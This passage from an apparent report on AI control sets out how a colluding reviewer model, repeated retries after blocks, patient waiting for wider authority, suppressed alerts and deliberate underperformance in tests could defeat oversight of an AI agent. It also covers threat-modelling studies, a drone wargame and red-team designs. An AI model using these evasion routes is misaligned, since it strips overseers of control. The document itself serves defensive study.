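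These results do not show how the reviewer would perform against a hostile agent. Anthropic tuned the reviewer to catch honest mistakes and excessive initiative, and says it does not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice. The reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from the same model family as the agents it checked.

Suppose the AI reviewer catches 89% of dangerous commands if it is honest and none if it is colluding with the agent, while a person catches 13.6%. The AI would catch more on average unless the chance of collusion were above about 85%, since 0.89 × 0.15 ≈ 0.136. Few people would put the chance that high. But a colluding reviewer would miss every command that mattered, with no sign of it to the company, whereas a tired person's misses would be scattered.

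The company therefore has reason to use an AI reviewer for most changes while keeping a protection that doesn't depend on any model, such as the delay on deletions. A reviewer model from another developer would also be less likely to share a hidden aim with the model it reviews, though it might share blind spots if both were trained on similar data.

A designer should also limit how many times the agent can try again after a block. Anthropic's system gives the agent the reason for each block and lets it look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system refers the matter to a person. This is reasonable for an honest agent, which usually finds another way to do the job. But if each dangerous attempt has a 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43% over three independent attempts and 98% over 20. For the most harmful kinds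 of action, one block should pause the agent until a person has looked at it.

### When to widen an agent's authority

A new agent will probably start with too little authority for some of its work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's access to what its current task needs, adjusting the limits as the task changes, and requiring explicit authorisation for any wider access.

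The person using an agent is a poor choice to authorise extra permissions in the middle of a task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) warns that if users must approve each extension of a narrow set of permissions, they are likely to grant broad ones so that they can get on with the work. Agents add to the problem because they often choose tools with more privileges than they need. A company can avoid overly broad grants by having someone outside the task decide on extensions, though this causes a delay, and by making each extension expire when the task ends.

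A company deciding whether to give an AI agent more authority should mainly consider the worst the agent could do with it, and whether the company would find out from evidence the agent does not control. A long clean record is not enough, because a hostile agent may be waiting for wider authority before it acts.

Suppose the company is considering two extensions of the agent's authority. One would let the agent change the wording of help pages without an engineer's approval. Engineers approve 50 such changes a day at three minutes each, so this would save them two and a half hours daily. If the deployment service accepts only plain text and not code, then at worst customers would read false instructions until somebody restored the old page. The other would let the agent delete old customer records by itself, which would save five minutes a week, but the company could lose its data. The company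 should grant the first extension and refuse the second, even if the agent has never made a mistake in either task.

Each new permission also has to be safe in combination with the old ones. If an agent has ten permissions, an eleventh creates ten new pairs to check, along with larger combinations. For example, an agent that can already read customers' error reports could copy them into the help pages once it is allowed to edit those pages. The company would have to remove the agent's access to the reports while it edits the pages, or give the two jobs to separate agents that cannot communicate.

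Before the company relies on human review to give the AI more authority, it should check that the review still works. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and watching for warning signs, such as reviewers who spend no longer on complicated changes than on simple ones. They caution that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their measured performance instead of reviewing carefully. A reviewer who knows that the company tracks review time can leave a page open without reading it, but catching planted errors is harder to fake.

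Taking authority back should be easier than granting it. The company might require two people to approve any extension but let any engineer on call cancel one immediately. This would also give someone clear authority to restrict a model already in use, which Carlucci and colleagues found missing from public documents. The power to cancel is of little use if nobody can do the agent's work in the meantime. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their task without AI so that they keep the skills to judge it. Engineers who release some software by hand every month would also be less reluctant to switch the agent off.

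## Testing the analysis with an opposing team

Dividing work this way protects a company only against the problems its designers foresaw, and people who list threats rarely notice what they have left out. In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) asked 12 medical-device security experts to find threats to mock devices. Several proposed a defence for a component before naming any threat, and the researchers saw nobody check the finished analysis for gaps. The study did not measure what the experts missed, but an analyst who starts from familiar defences will tend to list the attacks that those defences stop.

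In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students look for threats using a standard checklist of six kinds of threat. The students overlooked 64–69% of the threats and did not seem to realise how many they had missed. In the main part of the study, teams that spent more hours on the task did not find noticeably more threats. Professionals might do better, but rereading one's own list is probably a poor remedy for anyone. *Fault trees*, an experimental study of how people judge fault-tree diagrams, found that people were "quite insensitive" to what had been left out of them.

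An audit catches a different kind of mistake. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) reports an audit of a government project that was applying STPA to an important information system. The project had not addressed 57 of 70 items in an industry standard at all, although the standard came out only in March 2025. The audit explained why the project was going badly. But analysts can follow every step of a method correctly and still overlook an attack, and the best way to find out is to have a red team look for one. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes a red team's purpose as helping defenders find strategies that work in real operations.

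### The drone wargame

In March 2026, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute presented a wargame that tested a hazard analysis in this way (*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*). The system is a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base. One operator tells an AI agent what they want, and the agent directs the drones through software tools and relays status reports and alerts back to the operator. A computer vision model identifies what the sensors pick up.

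The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences, preferring defences that would work against several attacks. The attackers used a modified version, in which they picked the losses they wanted to cause. They did not know how the defenders had built the system, so they worked out what any such drone must be able to do: plan a mission, turn the plan into actions, hold its route, avoid obstacles, and recognise things worth reporting. Then they looked for attacks that would work however the defenders had built these functions, and listed what they would need to find out first. The defenders' system did have all five functions, so keeping the design secret had concealed little from the attackers.

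Both teams listed the same four losses: death or injury, loss of equipment, failure to defend the base, and loss of sensitive information. The defenders listed death or injury first and loss of information last, while the attackers listed loss of information first and failure to defend the base second. If the order reflects priorities, the defenders may have been working hardest to prevent losses that the attackers cared less about.

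The hazards also largely matched.

| Defenders' hazards | Attackers' hazards |
| --- | --- |
| A drone flies too close to other objects in the air | A drone flies too close to other aircraft |
| A drone flies too close to terrain | A drone flies too close to the ground or to objects |
| The system reports an enemy who is not there, or misses one who is | A drone cannot collect and report mission data accurately |
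| The system uses an insecure channel, or gives information to someone unauthorised | A drone cannot protect mission data |
| An adversary captures a drone | A malicious person gets physical access to a drone |
| None listed | A drone becomes uncontrollable |

The defenders had covered some results of losing control of a drone, such as collisions, but they missed that it could also fly away without hitting anything and leave part of the perimeter unguarded. The omission is awkward because this is the hazard that most resembles an AI that stops obeying.

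The attackers came up with 21 attacks, of which 20 (95%) were relevant to the defenders' system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21 (52%), and 10 of the 21 (48%) succeeded at least in part.

In one failed attack, enemy troops disguised themselves as the base's own forces, which must not trigger an alert from the system. The defenders had already planned to give friendly forces visual tags that the system could recognise.

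One successful attack exploited the drones' programmed response of leaving their route to investigate anything ambiguous. The attackers would create ambiguous signals in one place to draw a drone away from the real threat in another. The defenders had no countermeasure. No component fails in this attack, because the drone investigates as its designers intended.

Another attack set off alerts across all the drones until the single operator could not keep up. Suppose 20 drones each raise an alert every four minutes, for a total of five a minute, and the operator needs 30 seconds for each. The backlog grows by three alerts a minute. After 20 minutes, 60 alerts are waiting, and a real one that joins the queue then will wait half an hour. A company can protect the reviewers of a coding agent by delaying extra requests, but the drone alerts can't safely be delayed because an intruder may already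 be at the fence. The defenders would have to group or rank the alerts, and would then depend on whatever did the ranking.

### How much the results show

Someone who picked one of the 21 attacks at random would make some progress about half the time, but someone who had worked out which ten were promising would use only those. The 48% is therefore not the success rate to expect from a real attacker.

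The 52% figure also measures something different from the 48% figure, since the first is about the analysis and the second is about the defences. An attack that was foreseen may still succeed if the defence is weak, and a general defence may stop one that nobody foresaw. To judge whether foresight helped, one would compare the success rates of anticipated and unanticipated attacks, which can't be worked out from the totals. If nine of the ten successful attacks were unanticipated, foresight helped a great deal, because only one of the ten anticipated attacks succeeded, against nine of the other 11. If five were unanticipated, foresight made almost no difference.

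Most of the outcomes were judged on paper, and some were hard to judge. In one attack, enemy troops wear a printed pattern designed to confuse the computer vision model. The defenders had considered two countermeasures, but whether these would work depends on the model and the pattern, so the attack was recorded as needing practical testing. Walsh and colleagues count this as a benefit of wargaming, because it shows which defences to test. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) recommends a similar exercise, in which one team carries out a military mission and another tries to stop it by cyberattack. It does so partly because the exercise is a low-cost way to decide what to test later. The alert attack also needs a practical test, with real operators, since a diagram does not show how many alerts a person can handle.

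Walsh and colleagues also conclude that STPA-Sec directs attackers towards serious losses and the system as a whole. They cite earlier research from their institute that found red teams for generative AI often attack only the model and overlook real harm. The list of attacks, which includes jamming, drained batteries and bad weather, fits their conclusion. But this was a single exercise with no comparison group of attackers working in their usual way, so it can't show how much the method contributed. Both teams also used versions of one method and may have shared its blind spots, so their agreement about losses and hazards is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks.

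### If the opposing team played the AI

The attackers in the drone wargame were outside the AI and had to fool it, jam it or distract it. A team that played the agent would start between the operator and the drones. It could leave out an important alert or pass on every trivial one, so it would not need disguises or false signals. The friendly-force tags would not help against an agent that recognises an intruder and does not report it. The defenders would need a way to get the vision model's detections to the operator without passing them through the agent.

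Working with incomplete knowledge was realistic for outsiders, but it would be too generous to the defenders here. Before the game starts, the team playing the AI would need to know:

- what the agent can read, change and send, including any code of its own safeguards
- what the agent could have learned about the checks, such as which requests reviewers reject and when nobody is on duty
- what the agent remembers from one task to the next, and whether copies of it can communicate
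- what the agent is trying to achieve

Nobody knows what a real AI is aiming for, so the opposing team should play several aims in separate rounds. A team told to steal data will behave like a spy, while one told only to get the highest possible score might do something closer to what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, which a spy would have had little reason to do.

Unlike an outside attacker, the team would also have to do the agent's real tasks, because a company would soon replace an agent that did no useful work. The team should lose if the overseers catch it. The overseers should be the people who would do the job in practice, and they should not know which sessions are hostile. *Cyber Maneuver, Operations, and Combat* (Dodson and Bradley, 2022) describes a cyber wargame with some of these features, in which each side gets limited information and the opposing force has a real chance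 to win. Most sessions should be honest, so that the referees can count false accusations. If five of 50 sessions are hostile, overseers who stop four of them have done well, unless they also stop 15 of the 45 honest ones.

One round of testing would not be enough, because a strategic component responds to repairs. *Red Kraken*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes a wargame in which an AI agent played China. In the third move, while the American side was still defending a broad range of targets, the agent attacked undefended logistics software. It had moved from disrupting systems to corrupting the information that people used to make decisions. In a game about an untrusted AI, the defenders should make repairs after each round, and the team playing the AI should then get another turn, using whatever the AI could have learned about those repairs.

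It seems safest to make up the opposing team from people, the model itself and a model from another developer, and to judge the defences by the best attack that any of them finds. People cannot work at an agent's speed or act as a thousand copies at once, so they will miss attacks that depend on volume. The company could instruct the model itself to attack, but a model with a hidden aim would have a reason to hold back, as it would in any capability test. The people should not all be programmers, who might not think to exploit a tired overseer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends teams with a mix of skills who also examine how technical and social factors interact.

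### When the team finds no attack

A successful attack in a realistic test is firm evidence of a weakness. If the opposing team finds no successful attack, the test shows only that this team found no way to cause the loss with the knowledge, access and time it had. That result is evidence about the controls and does not show that the AI is honest.

Nuclear regulators have long dealt with the same limitation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has mock attackers assault nuclear sites to test the guards. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, the defence was effective in 30 of 33 exercises in 2025, marginal in one and ineffective in two. The attackers must match a "design-basis threat", a defined set of equipment, tactics and other characteristics. A good result therefore shows that the guards could stop that adversary,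 but is much weaker evidence that they could stop a stronger one. For an AI, the company would have to define the threat by the agent's access, knowledge and skill, and a new model could exceed that definition as soon as it is introduced.

A good result also doesn't last forever. The NRC reports that its inspectors still find deficiencies during the exercises, even after many earlier exercises. Results were more alarming under an older version of the programme. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* reports that 57 plants had been tested by 1998, and 27 had failed to stop the mock attackers even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear security, but the figures show why a plan that looks sound on paper still needs a live test.

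How reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how good the team is at finding things. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its controls have a serious hole, and that the team would find such a hole with probability q. If the team finds nothing, the chance that there is a hole falls to:

P(hole | nothing found) = 0.5(1 − q) / (0.5(1 − q) + 0.5) = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

If an analysis has a 50% chance of containing a hole, and a strong opposing team that finds 70% of holes searches it and finds none, the chance falls to 23%. If the team is weak and finds only 20% of holes, the chance falls only to 44%.

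The company can estimate q by planting holes in a copy of the system, much as it would plant harmful changes to test its reviewers. If the team finds seven out of ten, the best estimate is 70%, but with so few holes the true figure could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The chance of a remaining hole would then be between about 6% and 39%. Even this range is probably too optimistic, because the company can plant only the kinds of hole it has already thought of.
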